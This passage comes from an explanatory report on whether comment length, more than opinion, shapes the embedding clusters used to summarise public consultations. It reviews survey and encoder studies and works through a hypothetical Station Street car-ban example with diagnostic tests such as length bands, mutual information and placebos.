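Some findings from embeddings hold up better. Liu and Shu reanalyzed an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people wrote short stories, some of them after receiving an idea from an AI. The stories with an AI idea were more alike and 10 to 17% longer. When Liu and Shu embedded 293 stories again, the difference in similarity appeared under all three encoders. Under DeBERTa, the difference was still 0.21 standard deviations after they controlled for length, although the evidence was then weaker (p = 0.06).

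They also rated how exposed 31 published studies of similar writing were to the length effect, and judged that ten had at least a medium risk. The ten were six of the twelve studies that compared different periods and only four of the nineteen that compared groups at a single time. A rating of medium or higher means only that the conditions for an error are present.

Length may affect cluster maps of consultations more than it affects the safer kind of study, even though consultations usually take place over a few weeks and most tools use encoders trained on sentence pairs. A cluster map compares individual comments, whose lengths can differ by a factor of fifty, while those studies compare the averages of whole groups, often of texts with similar lengths.

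### The same average, different clusters

You can't tell from an average similarity which comments will end up together. Suppose there are four comments on the Station Street ban: a short one and a long one for it, and a short one and a long one against it. If the two pairs with the same view each have a similarity of 0.9 and the other four pairs have 0.4, the average is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4) / 6, or 0.57, and any sensible method would produce one cluster for the ban and one against it. If instead the two pairs with the same length have 0.9 and the others 0.4, the average is still 0.57, but the clusters are short comments and long comments.

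Higher similarity among long comments doesn't necessarily produce clusters of long comments, because each comment's nearest neighbours may stay the same. The Reddit and Stack Exchange results show that length can distort similarity scores, by a lot under some encoders. Liu and Shu didn't study how often this moves a person's comment into a different cluster.

A small demonstration suggests that subject can easily outweigh length. *Embedding Models*, from the news-monitoring GDELT Project, compared 20 short and long texts about the pandemic. With a Google encoder, a 38-word passage about social distancing had a similarity of 0.84 with a seven-word sentence on the same subject, but only 0.66 with a 61-word passage about rising infections. Length may still have played a part, since twelve short texts about infections and hospitals scored between 0.52 and 0.61 with the social distancing passage,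 all below the 61-word passage's 0.66. With so few texts, this is little more than an anecdote, and it compares different subjects, which are probably easier for an encoder to separate than opposite views on one subject.

### Topic lengths in 249,000 posts

The most direct evidence about clusters comes from *Post Length Investigation*, an undated notebook by an analyst in a commercial data science team. The team regularly clustered tweets together with much longer forum posts and suspected that length was affecting the results. The analyst used all-mpnet-base-v2 to embed about 249,000 posts on AI, none longer than 2,000 characters. UMAP and HDBSCAN produced 45 topics and left 56% of the posts as outliers.

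The analyst found that average length differed significantly between topics. With so many posts, though, even trivial differences would be significant. A more useful figure is the share of the variation in length that lies between topics, which we can calculate from the notebook's tables. The variation between topics reflects how far each topic's average length is from the overall average. The variation within topics reflects how far each post is from its own topic's average. The share is

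variation between topics / (variation between topics + variation within topics)

It would be 0 if every topic had the same average length, and 1 if all the posts in a topic were equally long.

| Grouping | Between topics (million squared characters) | Within topics | Share between topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic, with outlier bin | 495 | 7,736 | 6.0% |
| BERTopic, without outlier bin | 463 | 3,914 | 10.6% |
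| Word-count model, without unassigned posts | 839 | 24,360 | 3.3% |

Random grouping would give a share well under 0.1%, so post length does differ between topics, but not by much. Without the outliers, the standard deviation was about 200 characters for individual posts and about 65 for topic averages. Most topics evidently contained both short and long posts.

Three of the 45 topics account for more than half of the variation between topics in the 10.6% figure. Comments in one topic, about gaming, averaged 377 characters. The other two topics consisted of short replies, averaging 77 and 84 characters. The remaining 42 topics differed much less, so an analyst looking for a length effect might learn more from the few most extreme clusters than from an overall percentage.

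The word-count model is latent Dirichlet allocation, an older method that finds topics from the words that occur together and uses no embeddings. Its lower share is weak evidence that embeddings add to the differences in length. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the model could assign a post to several topics, and the table counts the post once for each. Posts appear more than 2.5 times on average, which probably makes the topics' average lengths more alike.

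The tables also show that posts in the outlier bin and posts in topics differed in average length by only about 23 characters. Lengths varied less in the outlier bin, with a standard deviation of about 166 characters. If HDBSCAN had mainly rejected long posts, we would expect a larger gap in average length and more variation among the outliers. This is evidence against long comments usually ending up as outliers, at least in this collection. It is weaker evidence about very short comments, because they have little influence on a standard deviation measured in characters.

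### Short posts, or posts that begin with a mention?

A difference in length between topics doesn't prove that length created the topics. Gaming posts may be long because people who discuss games write a lot. The analyst raised this possibility and noted that the topics mostly seemed valid.

The explanations are hard to separate in the topic whose posts averaged 77 characters. Its 3,388 posts were all short and seemed to express some unease about AI, but 3,331 of them (98%) also began with a mention, the @ sign and account name that people use to reply to someone. More than 80% of the posts in the topic averaging 84 characters, which consisted largely of compliments, also began with a mention.

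To see what held these topics together, the analyst deleted all mentions and ran the clustering again. The posts were still short, but 74% of the first topic and 66% of the second moved to the outlier bin. Another 20% of the compliments ended up in a new topic of people congratulating each other. If brevity alone had held the two topics together, they should have survived, so the mentions were probably much of the reason these posts were grouped.

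Some of this movement may have been chance, because the outlier bin changed a lot whenever the analyst altered anything. In a separate test on single sentences, just lowercasing the text moved about 30% of one topic into the outlier bin. The losses after deleting the mentions were more than twice as large, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them.

### A test that used topic numbers as measurements

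The analyst also split the posts into 569,464 sentences and clustered those. Among posts with at least one sentence in a topic, about 20% had sentences in more than one topic. This supports the concern that assigning each comment to a single cluster hides some of what people wrote.

After the split, a test found no significant relationship between length and topic (p = 0.80), and the analyst concluded that splitting might have removed or reduced the effect of length. The test can't support that conclusion because it measured whether longer sentences had higher topic numbers, and those numbers are only labels. Renumbering the topics would change the result even if every sentence stayed in the same topic.

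The correct test would have treated the topics as categories and compared their average lengths, as the analyst had done for whole posts. The notebook's charts still showed several topics with unusually short sentences. The same mistake produced a highly significant but equally meaningless result for the posts without mentions.

### Evidence from mixed sources

The notebook's posts came from several platforms, and this may matter as much as their length. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) tested whether texts cluster by source instead of subject. In one comparison, they combined summaries of bills in the US Congress with newspaper articles, 2,613 texts in all, which people had already sorted into 21 policy areas such as education. They used k-means to make 21 clusters and scored how well these matched the policy areas, with 0 meaning no better than chance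 and 1 meaning a perfect match.

The average score across ten encoders was only 0.13. When the researchers removed the part of each embedding that a simple linear model could use to tell bills from news, the average doubled to 0.26. Evidently, something unrelated to the policy area had influenced which clusters many of the texts fell into. The ten encoders included a MiniLM model and all-mpnet-base-v2, both common in topic modelling.

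This is stronger evidence than the notebook offers, because it measures cluster membership against an independent standard. But Fan and colleagues didn't separate length from the differences in vocabulary, format and style between bill summaries and news articles, so the result can't be attributed to length in particular. It does show that clusters can follow a feature of the texts that the analyst doesn't care about, as they would if length affected them.

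No published study appears to have measured how much comment length affects cluster membership in a public consultation or an opinion survey. The childcare survey comes closest, but Jiang and colleagues didn't report how long the answers in each topic were.

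## Who writes short and long comments, and what can they lose?

If comment length affects clusters, it matters who writes short comments. In surveys, people with less formal education tend to write shorter answers to open questions, and phone users often do too. However, answer length varies far more among individuals within a group than between group averages.

### Education and age

Education is most consistently linked to comment length. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* compares answers to 19 open questions from online surveys of American adults. Answers from people with a postgraduate degree averaged 107 characters, compared with 74 for people with a high school diploma or less. Length differed little between most other demographic groups.

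At six characters per word, those averages are about 18 and 12 words. In the toy model, two unrelated 18-word comments have a similarity of 0.55 and two unrelated 12-word comments have 0.48, a much smaller difference than between five-word and 300-word comments. The averages don't show how many people in each group wrote only a word or two, and those people can lose the most.

*Measuring the Response Quality of Open-Ended Questions in a Demographic Web Survey* (Xu, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap among 433 Dutch women who explained what made them certain or uncertain about having children. With age, device and question wording held constant, women with the lowest level of education wrote 57% as many words as the most highly educated (a coefficient of −0.563 on the logarithm of word count). Women with a middle level of education wrote 76% as many. Only 33 women were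 in the lowest group, so their true shortfall could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%.

Older women also wrote less, by about 30% for each ten years of age. The subject may explain some of this, since a woman in her forties may have a simpler answer than one of 25, and one answer was just "Too old". On a follow-up question, the difference was about 14% per ten years. Age, education and device together explained only about 8% of the variation in the length of the first answer, so an analyst can't infer much about a writer from a word count.

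Literacy and first language probably matter too, but none of these researchers reported answer length by either. Some surveys leave out the people most likely to struggle with the language. The Dutch panel admits only households where somebody speaks Dutch. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues surveyed Italian speakers about chatbots for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) and excluded 100 responses from people whose Italian was below an advanced level. A public consultation usually has no such filter, so it may receive more short comments from people writing in a second language than these surveys suggest.

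### Phones, voices and interest

In the Pew Research Center surveys, answers averaged 113 characters on computers and 80 on phones. For a question about what "privacy" means, the averages were 89 and 59. These are simple averages, so part of the gap may come from differences between the people who use phones and those who use computers. Xu and colleagues, however, found no clear difference in length between devices. Their estimate is compatible with phone and tablet users writing anything from 18% fewer words to 16% more.

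When an AI system interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, those who spoke gave much longer answers than those who typed (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Conversational Interviewing*). The median was 556 words for people who spoke and 222 for people who typed. The spoken and typed versions also used different language models and interfaces, so speaking may not account for the whole gap. If an analyst joined each person's answers into one text, an encoder with a 512-token limit would truncate the typical spoken interview but not the typical typed one, assuming 1.5 tokens per word.

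Offering voice input can also reduce the share of people who answer. Revilla and Couper (2026), in *Expanding Survey Response Options*, asked people in Spain to explain their views on nursing homes. When the form offered only a text box, 96% answered the first question, compared with 66% when it asked for a voice recording and offered a text box only to those who skipped the recording. Answers in the voice groups were longer but came from a smaller share of the people asked.

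It is unclear whether letting people record their comments by voice would help those who write least. Revilla and Couper describe an earlier German test in which voice recording encouraged answers from older, less educated and less politically interested people, but the typed version of the question drew more than twice as many comments.

The people most interested in a subject may not say the most about it. *The Sound of Respondents* used recordings of Germans speaking about political parties to predict how interested each person was. People with medium predicted interest gave the longest answers. However, the predictions were only weakly related to people's self-reported interest, so they may reflect something else, such as how lively a person sounds.

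### Unable to write more, or unwilling?

A person may write three words because writing is difficult or because three words seem enough. The comment alone doesn't show which, but experiments can help. If a small change to the form produces longer answers, at least some of the people who wrote short ones could have written more.

Smyth and colleagues (2009) found that a larger answer box substantially improved the answers of people who responded late to a survey, but had little effect on early responders. Adding an explanation that stressed the length and quality of answers improved both groups' responses. This suggests that many short answers came from people who could have written more.

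Question wording can affect comment length as much as education does. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned women to different versions of their follow-up question. Those asked to "tell us more" wrote about 48% more words than those asked for three main reasons. On the same question, women with a middle level of education wrote about 23% fewer words than the most highly educated.

Tiredness also affects how much people write. In the typed interviews that Wuttke and colleagues ran, answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange, although people's ability to write presumably hadn't changed.

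None of these experiments shows how much of the education gap comes from ability. Less educated people might find writing harder, or they might doubt that anyone will act on what they write. Asking everyone for more detail can also lead more people to skip the question. The median share of people who skipped a question was 12% when Pew asked for one word or a short sentence, and 17% when it asked for several sentences.

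### A short answer can be complete

Word count is a poor measure of thought, as two answers from the Dutch survey show. One woman gave three reasons for being unsure about having children: money, the difficulty of keeping a family happy, and not finding life interesting enough to wish it on a child. Another woman wrote more but gave only one reason, her first child's condition.

*Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (2026) cites a study in which spoken answers had about three times as many words as written ones but only 0.3 more themes. Revilla and Couper also found somewhat more themes when they encouraged people to record their answers, mainly on the second of their two questions. The extra words therefore add some content, but much of the additional length may be repetition or elaboration.

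On Station Street, the shopkeeper's 200-word comment expresses the same position as "Cars should stay" but adds reasons that the council may need. The shorter comment is not a sign of low literacy or a weaker opinion.

### How a report can lose a short answer

Savoldi and colleagues removed every answer of fewer than three characters before clustering the rest with BERTopic. This rule deletes "No" but keeps "No." with a full stop. It probably did little harm in a survey about how people use chatbots, but in a consultation on the car ban it would delete clear objections.

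Others go into the outlier bin, as more than a quarter of the childcare answers did in every version of BERTopic that Jiang and colleagues ran. A short answer can also be placed in a cluster but then hidden by a vague label. Savoldi and colleagues instructed a language model to describe each cluster in up to 300 words, but to write only "Negative answers" if the responses were just "no" or "none". That makes sense when people have nothing to add, but if a council used the same instruction for the car ban, forty objectors could get two words while a smaller cluster got a full description. A heading such as "General comments" would not even show that they objected.

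The opposite error is to report a camp that doesn't exist. If an encoder placed "Good idea", "Bad idea" and "Not sure" together because of their form, a language model could still give the group a plausible title, such as "Residents with strong instincts about the ban". The report would then present people who disagree with each other as a bloc.

Long comments influence a cluster's description more than short ones do. When BERTopic picks out label words, one 200-word comment supplies as much text as 40 comments of five words each. Long comments also offer more sentences to quote, and a report writer looking for a vivid passage is unlikely to choose a one-word answer.

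Counting passages instead of people has a similar effect. Wuttke and colleagues split their interviews into 16,034 segments and reported how often supporters of each party raised each topic. Humanitarian concerns made up 1% of the segments from supporters of the right-wing AfD and 12% of those from supporters of the left-wing Die Linke. This reasonably describes what people talked about, but it gives a person who produced twice as many segments roughly twice the weight.

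### What happens to 46% opposition?

Suppose 1,000 people comment on a plan, and each either supports or opposes it. Of the 300 who write fewer than six words, 180 (60%) oppose the plan. Of the other 700, 280 (40%) oppose it. In total, 460 people (46%) oppose the plan.

If the software drops half of the short comments at random, 90 short objections remain. The report now counts 370 opponents among 850 people, or 43.5%. More generally, if it keeps a share r of the short comments and a share q of the others, measured opposition is

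(180r + 280q) / (300r + 700q)

When r and q are equal, they cancel out and the result is 46%, so a high exclusion rate doesn't distort the result by itself. Losing comments distorts the result only if the software excludes short and long comments at different rates and their writers hold different views, or if the losses depend on the writers' views in some other way.

| Comments dropped | Comments left | Measured opposition |
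|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 46.0% |
| 30% of short and 30% of other comments, at random | 700 | 46.0% |
| 50% of short and 20% of other comments, at random | 710 | 44.2% |
| 50% of short comments, at random | 850 | 43.5% |
| All short comments | 700 | 40.0% |
| 150 short comments, all from opponents | 850 | 36.5% |
| 150 short comments, including all 120 from supporters | 850 | 50.6% |

The last two rows matter because HDBSCAN tends to drop unusual answers rather than a random selection. If most opponents write "No" and supporters write varied comments such as "About time" or "Safer for kids", HDBSCAN could drop mainly supporters' comments. Opposition would then look higher than it is, and in the extreme case a minority would look like a majority. An analyst who knows only that 150 short comments are missing can't tell which side the results overstate.

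Long comments can skew the report even if the software drops nobody. If the short comments average 4 words and the others 60, whatever the writer's view, the short ones supply 1,200 of the 43,200 words, or less than 3%, although they come from 30% of the participants. Opponents would write about 41% of the words, so a summary that weights views by word count would understate opposition by about five percentage points.

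### Do some groups lose more than others?

A social group loses representation only if its members write more than their share of the comments that the software drops. Suppose half of the 1,000 participants have no education beyond school, and they write 200 of the 300 short comments. Dropping half of the short comments at random removes 100 people from this group and 50 from the other. The group then makes up 47% of the remaining participants, down from 50% of the original ones.

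That loss is modest, but larger ones can occur before any clustering. In the American surveys, a median of 13% of people skipped an open question, compared with an average of 1 to 2% for multiple-choice questions, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates than others?* Among people who leaned towards neither main party, the median was 31%. Women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults, and people with less education were also more likely to skip. In the Italian survey, which people chose to join, 69% of participants were graduates, compared with about 15% of the population.

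Changing how much each person counts can alter the results considerably. Pais, Holan and Parker (2025), in *Topic Modeling for Free-Response Text Data from a Complex Survey*, analysed 5,389 answers from 2020 about the most important problem facing the United States. The largest topic, which covered the pandemic, healthcare and inequality, had a 40% share when every answer counted equally and 53% when the researchers weighted the answers to allow for how the survey had selected people. The weights also affected which words defined each topic, so counting alone doesn't explain the gap. Leaving a comment out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so this example suggests that excluding comments can also change the results a lot.

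No published consultation or survey appears to have measured how education affects comment length and how length in turn affects whether a view is lost, or to have reported exclusion rates by social group. In the childcare survey, Jiang and colleagues had data on the education, race and income of most of the 4,873 providers who wrote the answers, and they knew how many answers BERTopic had left out. But they reported the exclusions only for the survey as a whole, so the published results don't show whether providers with less education were more likely to be left out.

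## How can an analyst tell a cluster of views from a cluster of lengths?

If the comments in one cluster are much longer than those in another, length may have shaped the clusters. But people on one side of a question may also write more than people on the other.

Unhappy people often write more. Borg and Zuell (2012), in *Write‐in comments in employee surveys*, analysed about 75,000 comments from staff at a multinational IT company. Negative comments were longer than positive ones, and dissatisfied employees were more likely to comment at all. In a French hospital survey, patients wrote an average of 93 characters about good points and 145 about bad ones (*Using patient comments from a standardised experience survey to investigate their perceptions*). *Differences in experiences of care between patients diagnosed with metastatic cancer* reports that English cancer patients gave more detail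 about bad experiences, while their praise tended to be general. Software that perfectly separated complaints from praise would therefore produce a cluster of complaints that were longer, on average, than the comments in the other cluster.

Length can reflect other real differences too. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, people with minority identities wrote longer descriptions of their identities than other people did. They were also more likely to feel that their text added important details the multiple-choice questions had missed.

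The pattern varies between collections. *Towards Understanding Political Interactions on Instagram* (2019) found shorter comments under the posts of Italy's conservative parties than under those of the Democratic Party and the Five Star Movement. In the two Reddit forums, length was almost useless for telling the political camps apart. Liu and Shu got a score of 0.51, which means that, given one comment from each camp, they could use length to tell which was which about 51% of the time.

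### Four hundred comments on Station Street

Suppose 400 people comment on the car ban, half of them briefly and half at length. Supporters and opponents are equally common among the short comments and among the long ones. The software finds two clusters:

| | Short, for the ban | Short, against | Long, for the ban | Long, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 85 | 85 | 15 | 15 |
| Cluster B | 15 | 15 | 85 | 85 |

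Cluster A has 170 short comments and 30 long ones, and cluster B has the reverse. Both clusters are evenly split on the ban.

Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures, in bits, how much it helps to know one label when guessing another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For clusters c and lengths l, the formula is

I = Σ p(c, l) × log₂[ p(c, l) / (p(c) × p(l)) ]

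where p(c, l) is the share of all comments that have that cluster and that length. The 170 short comments in cluster A are 0.425 of the total. If cluster and length were unrelated, the share would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so these comments add 0.425 × log₂(1.7), or 0.325. The 30 long comments in cluster A add 0.075 × log₂(0.3), or −0.130. Cluster B contributes the same amounts, which brings the total to 0.39 bits.

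Each combination of cluster and view has a share of exactly 0.25, which is the share expected if the two were unrelated. Knowing a comment's cluster therefore gives 0.39 bits of information about its length but none about its author's view. A council would be wrong to treat the two clusters as camps of opinion.

### When opponents write more

The example is easy to interpret because length and view are unrelated in it. Suppose instead that opponents tend to write longer comments, so that 140 of the 200 short comments support the ban and 140 of the 200 long ones oppose it.

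One hypothetical program sorts comments only by length and puts 85% of the short ones and 15% of the long ones in cluster A. Another sorts only by view and puts 85% of supporters' comments and 15% of opponents' comments in cluster A.

| Cluster A | Sorting by length | Sorting by view |
|---|---|---|
| Short comments for the ban (of 140) | 119 | 119 |
| Short comments against (of 60) | 51 | 9 |
| Long comments for the ban (of 60) | 9 | 51 |
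| Long comments against (of 140) | 21 | 21 |
| Share of cluster A that is short | 85% | 64% |
| Share of cluster A that supports the ban | 64% | 85% |
| Information about length | 0.39 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Information about view | 0.06 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Information about view, within each length | 0 bits | 0.33 bits |

With both programs, most comments in cluster A are short, and most come from supporters. The program that ignores views still produces one cluster with 64% supporters and another with 64% opponents, which an analyst could mistake for a rough grouping by opinion. The program that ignores length produces clusters that differ in comment length, so an analyst who rejected every result with such a difference would reject a good one.

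An analyst can tell the two apart only by comparing comments of similar length. Among the short comments, the program that sorts by length puts 85% of supporters (119 of 140) and 85% of opponents (51 of 60) in cluster A, so once we know a comment's length, knowing its cluster doesn't help us predict the writer's view. Among the same comments, the program that sorts by view puts 85% of supporters but only 15% of opponents in cluster A.

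Liu rechecked the supposed change among conservatives on Reddit by comparing comments within length bands. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the jump in similarity at ChatGPT's release was 0.42 standard deviations when Liu compared all comments together. It fell to 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, when Liu compared only comments in the same fifth by length.

Length bands don't entirely remove the effect of length. For left-flaired users in the same forum, the banded scores still rose and fell with average comment length, and the correlation was 0.42 after Liu removed the long-term trends. The bands may be too wide, since the top one included every comment over 86 words.

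In a real consultation, the analyst usually doesn't know people's views, which is why the council wanted clusters. It makes sense to start with tests that need only the comments and, if those raise concern, to have people identify the views in a sample of comments.

### Count the lengths in each cluster

The easiest test is a table of clusters against length bands, with the outlier bin in its own row. Bands are better than averages because a cluster of 40-word comments can have the same average as one that mixes 5-word and 75-word comments. The band limits should suit the collection. Liu's lowest band ended at 15 words, about the average length of an answer in the childcare survey.

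Chance produces some mutual information, especially with many clusters and few comments. With 400 comments, it adds only about 0.002 bits on average for two clusters and two length bands, but roughly 0.2 bits for 30 clusters and five length bands. An analyst can estimate the amount for their own data by shuffling the cluster labels a few hundred times, recalculating the mutual information each time, and averaging the results.

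Very unequal comment lengths across clusters are a reason to keep investigating, but as the two programs show, an analyst can't tell the cause from the lengths alone. Similar lengths make a large length effect on the clusters unlikely, but they don't show that the clusters reflect views, because a shared topic or greeting could also group comments together.

### Shorten the long comments and cluster again

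If length helped to put a comment in cluster B, a shorter version might end up in cluster A. The analyst can cut each long comment to, say, 15 words, embed the excerpts and see which cluster each one falls in.

Some movement between clusters will always be due to chance, as the lowercasing test on posts about AI showed. It is therefore better to keep the original clusters and assign each excerpt to the nearest one than to rebuild the map. An analyst who does rebuild it can also rerun the process with a trivial change to the text to see how much movement to expect by chance.

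The bigger problem is that cutting a comment removes content. The first 15 words of the bus driver's comment contain only thanks, so we would expect that excerpt to leave the cluster even if length had no effect. It helps to take excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of each comment, and to count only those that a reader marks as still expressing the writer's view. If these excerpts move to the cluster of short comments from both sides of the debate, length becomes a more likely explanation, although the loss of the writers' other points could also explain the move.

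An analyst could instead lengthen short comments by repeating them, although an encoder may handle such unnatural text unusually.

### Write the same view at two lengths

An analyst can rewrite comments to change their length while keeping the view and the number of points the same. For example, an objection with a single reason, such as the shopkeeper's customers being unable to carry paint on the bus, can be written in about ten words and again in about a hundred, without adding a second reason. The analyst then does the same for a comment that supports the ban for one reason. If the encoder places the two objections closer to each other than to the supporting comments of the same length, the view outweighs length for that encoder.

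The analyst should start the comparison from the long version as well as the short one. In the toy model, a short objection passes easily because it is much closer to a long objection than to a short comment in favour of the ban. But the long objection is as close to a long comment in favour as it is to the short objection, a problem the analyst would miss by testing only short comments.

Writing hundreds of versions by hand is slow, and a language model may change more than the length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *RATE*, where they studied reward models, which score chatbot answers. To measure how much a score depended on a quality such as positive tone, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers in the opposite tone. GPT-4o also corrected nearly all the typos, so comparing originals with rewrites mixed the effect of tone with the effect of better spelling.

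Reber and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer twice. To measure the effect of length, an analyst would have the model shorten a long comment and then expand the short version again. The analyst would compare these two rewrites and ignore the original, so that both texts have the model's spelling and polish. Reber and colleagues prove that this comparison gives the right average effect if the model's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score.

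Two problems can arise when a model rewrites comments at different lengths to test how length affects their clusters. First, shortening a comment drops details, and expanding one like "Cars should stay" forces the model to invent some. The analyst can reduce this problem by giving the model a fixed list of points that both versions must make. Second, a comment can jump to another cluster when it crosses a boundary, so the effects of small changes don't simply add up. Measuring each version's distance to the cluster centres, as well as recording its cluster, helps with this.

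Even a clean result from the rewrites shows only that length can move a comment to a different cluster in this pipeline, not how many of the real comments it moved.

### Swap comments of the same length

The length-only placebo that Liu and Shu used on Reddit needs some adaptation for a single consultation. If an analyst replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length and reran the clustering, the result would be nearly useless. The replacements would be a random sample of the same comments, so the software would find much the same clusters whatever had caused them.

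The placebo works better when the clusters stay fixed and the analyst wants to explain how groups of participants are spread across them. In the placebo, each participant keeps their group label but is assigned the cluster of a random comment of the same length.

In the example where opponents write more, the program that sorts by length puts 64% of supporters and 36% of opponents in cluster A. The placebo gives the same percentages, so the mix of lengths accounts for the whole 28-point gap. The program that sorts by view puts 85% of supporters and 15% of opponents in cluster A, a gap of 70 points. For that program, the placebo gives 55.6% and 44.4%, a gap of about 11 points.

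This check takes minutes and needs no new embeddings. It does need a label for each participant that comes from outside the clustering, such as their view or whether they are a trader or a resident. As on Reddit, the placebo counts differences in content between short and long comments as part of the length effect.

Without labels, the analyst could take comments of the same lengths from many unrelated consultations, run them through the same pipeline and calculate how much information the clusters give about length. If the answer were 0.35 bits, a result of 0.39 bits on Station Street would be unremarkable. This is only a rough benchmark, because unrelated comments also cluster by subject, and some subjects attract longer comments.

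### Compare the clusters with coded views

The tests so far are about length. To tell whether the clusters reflect views, someone has to find out what the participants think, either by reading their comments or by asking them to vote.

To code comments by hand, an analyst would sample from every combination of cluster and length band and have two people code each comment as for, against or unclear, without seeing its cluster. The coders will still see how long each comment is, and they may be too quick to call short ones unclear. The sample can be small if the clusters differ a lot. With 50 comments per cluster in a band, the difference in support between two clusters has a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 85% support from 15%, but not 55% from 45%.

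The usual scores for comparing clusters with coded categories don't correct for length. Fan and colleagues used two of them. Purity is the share of comments that belong to the most common category in their cluster. The adjusted Rand index measures how often two groupings agree about whether a pair of texts belongs together, corrected for chance. The program that sorts by length ignores views completely, yet its purity on views is 64% and its adjusted Rand index is 0.08. Both scores are informative only within a length band, and purity also needs a baseline. Among the short comments, purity is 70%, but only because 70% of them support the ban.

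The codes must also record views rather than topics. An encoder's clusters could match the policy areas in Fan and colleagues' data perfectly and still put people who want opposite things in the same cluster.

### When wording and preference conflict

Votes measure people's views more directly than a coder's judgement does. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) used votes to test whether embeddings place people near the statements they agree with. The test used 11 datasets, with 1,462 participants and 3,958 statements in total. The data came from Polis, surveys in which people rated statements written by AI, and Remesh, a platform where people answer questions and vote on each other's answers.

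Each comparison used something a participant had written (a), a statement they preferred (p) and one they liked less (n). The encoder was right if it scored a as more similar to p than to n, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Blair and colleagues divide an embedding into two parts. The preference part S contains the directions that matter for whether people would endorse a statement, and the nuisance part T contains everything else, including wording and style. The difference between the two cosine similarities then splits exactly:

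cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

Here Δ_S = a_S · (p_S − n_S) depends only on the preference parts, and Δ_T = a_T · (p_T − n_T) only on the nuisance parts. Cosine similarity weights them equally. If people who agree also tend to use the same words, Δ_T helps the encoder choose correctly, and nobody notices that the choice depends partly on wording.

To make stance and wording conflict, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite participants' comments in two ways. One version kept the stance but changed the wording, and the other reversed the stance but kept nearly all the wording. This gave 875 hard comparisons. In one, the original comment said that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. The version that changed "legal" to "illegal" had a similarity of 0.87 with the original, while the reworded version of the same opinion had a similarity of 0.82.

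| Encoder | Natural comparisons | Hard comparisons | Natural, after retraining | Hard, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 61.1% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 58.6% | 27.4% |

On the natural comparisons, the four encoders were right 58 to 65% of the time. BERTopic's default encoder, which the researchers tested only on these comparisons, was right 55.7% of the time. On the hard comparisons, BGE-large and all-mpnet-base-v2 chose the statement with the opposite stance more than 90% of the time.

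The hard comparisons were designed to make Δ_T as misleading as possible, so they show that wording can outweigh stance. They don't establish Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the encoders' success on natural comparisons comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. Between two ordinary statements, Δ_T may be small, and Δ_S could still decide the result.

The experiment varied wording and did not isolate length. If length affects an embedding without reflecting a view, it belongs in the nuisance part, but these results don't show how large its share is. The instructions to GPT-4o set no length limit. In the example about religion, the original and the opposite-stance version both have 17 words, while the reworded version has 13. Length may therefore have slightly favoured the wrong answer, although a four-word difference probably matters much less than the shared vocabulary.

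### Retraining on conflicts, or learning from votes

Blair and colleagues also used such conflicts to retrain the encoders. A language model wrote opinions on 2,000 political and social issues, and GPT-4o rewrote them in the same two ways as before. Retraining sentence-T5-XL required only 750 of the resulting examples and less than 20 minutes on one processor.

They support the method with a theorem. Put a weight λ on the nuisance part, so that ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1. The training loss for one example is

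log(1 + e^−(Δ_S + λΔ_T))

Suppose that, whatever the preference parts are, the nuisance part never favours the right answer on average and sometimes favours the wrong one. Then the average loss is higher at λ = 1 than at any smaller λ down to 0. With Δ_S = 0.10 and Δ_T = −0.15, for example, the loss falls from 0.72 at λ = 1 to 0.64 at λ = 0. The loss would keep falling if λ went below zero, but the encoder would then start to penalise similar wording, so the researchers stopped training early.

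The theorem covers only data in which wording misleads. In real debates wording often helps, so the gains on natural comparisons had to be measured by experiment. They were small, with accuracy rising by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points. Among 442 participants held back for testing, the retrained sentence-T5-XL did better for 52% and worse for 31%. BGE-large and all-mpnet-base-v2 improved greatly on the hard comparisons but still got about 70% of them wrong.

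Sentence-T5-XL reached 80.0% on the hard comparisons when trained on examples in which wording and stance conflicted, but only 59.3% when trained on examples in which shared wording went with a shared stance.

GPT-4o then sorted 913 of the retrained encoder's remaining errors by cause. It attributed 61% to similar wording and another 20.5% to too little information in the participant's own text. The second category made up 73% of the errors in one Polis conversation, where comments were short, but only 6% in the surveys. A short comment can be clear and still contain too little information. For example, "Cars should stay" doesn't reveal how its author would vote on a statement about bus fares.

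Where participants have voted, Blair and colleagues found a simpler and more accurate method. They left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used the votes on each topic to learn a projection L that reduces its embeddings to 20 numbers. The predicted preference of a participant with text a for a statement x is then

U = −|Lᵀa − Lᵀx|²

so people should prefer statements that are close to their own text after the projection. Accuracy was 77.6% on natural comparisons and 81.1% on hard ones. The preference information must therefore have been in the original embeddings already, although cosine similarity made poor use of it. About 50 comparisons per topic were enough to beat the retrained encoder on average. A person who agrees with five statements and disagrees with five others supplies 25 comparisons, but an analyst would want them from many more than two people.

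A projection learned from votes can also pick up length if length helps to predict those votes, as it would if opponents of the car ban wrote more. Blair and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with wording, and that their original projection kept some nuisance directions that happened to correlate with people's preferences. When they learned the projection from the retrained encoder, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 81.1% to 87.4%, while accuracy on natural ones barely changed. An analyst who uses such a projection should still check the clusters within length bands.

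### Do people agree with their own cluster?

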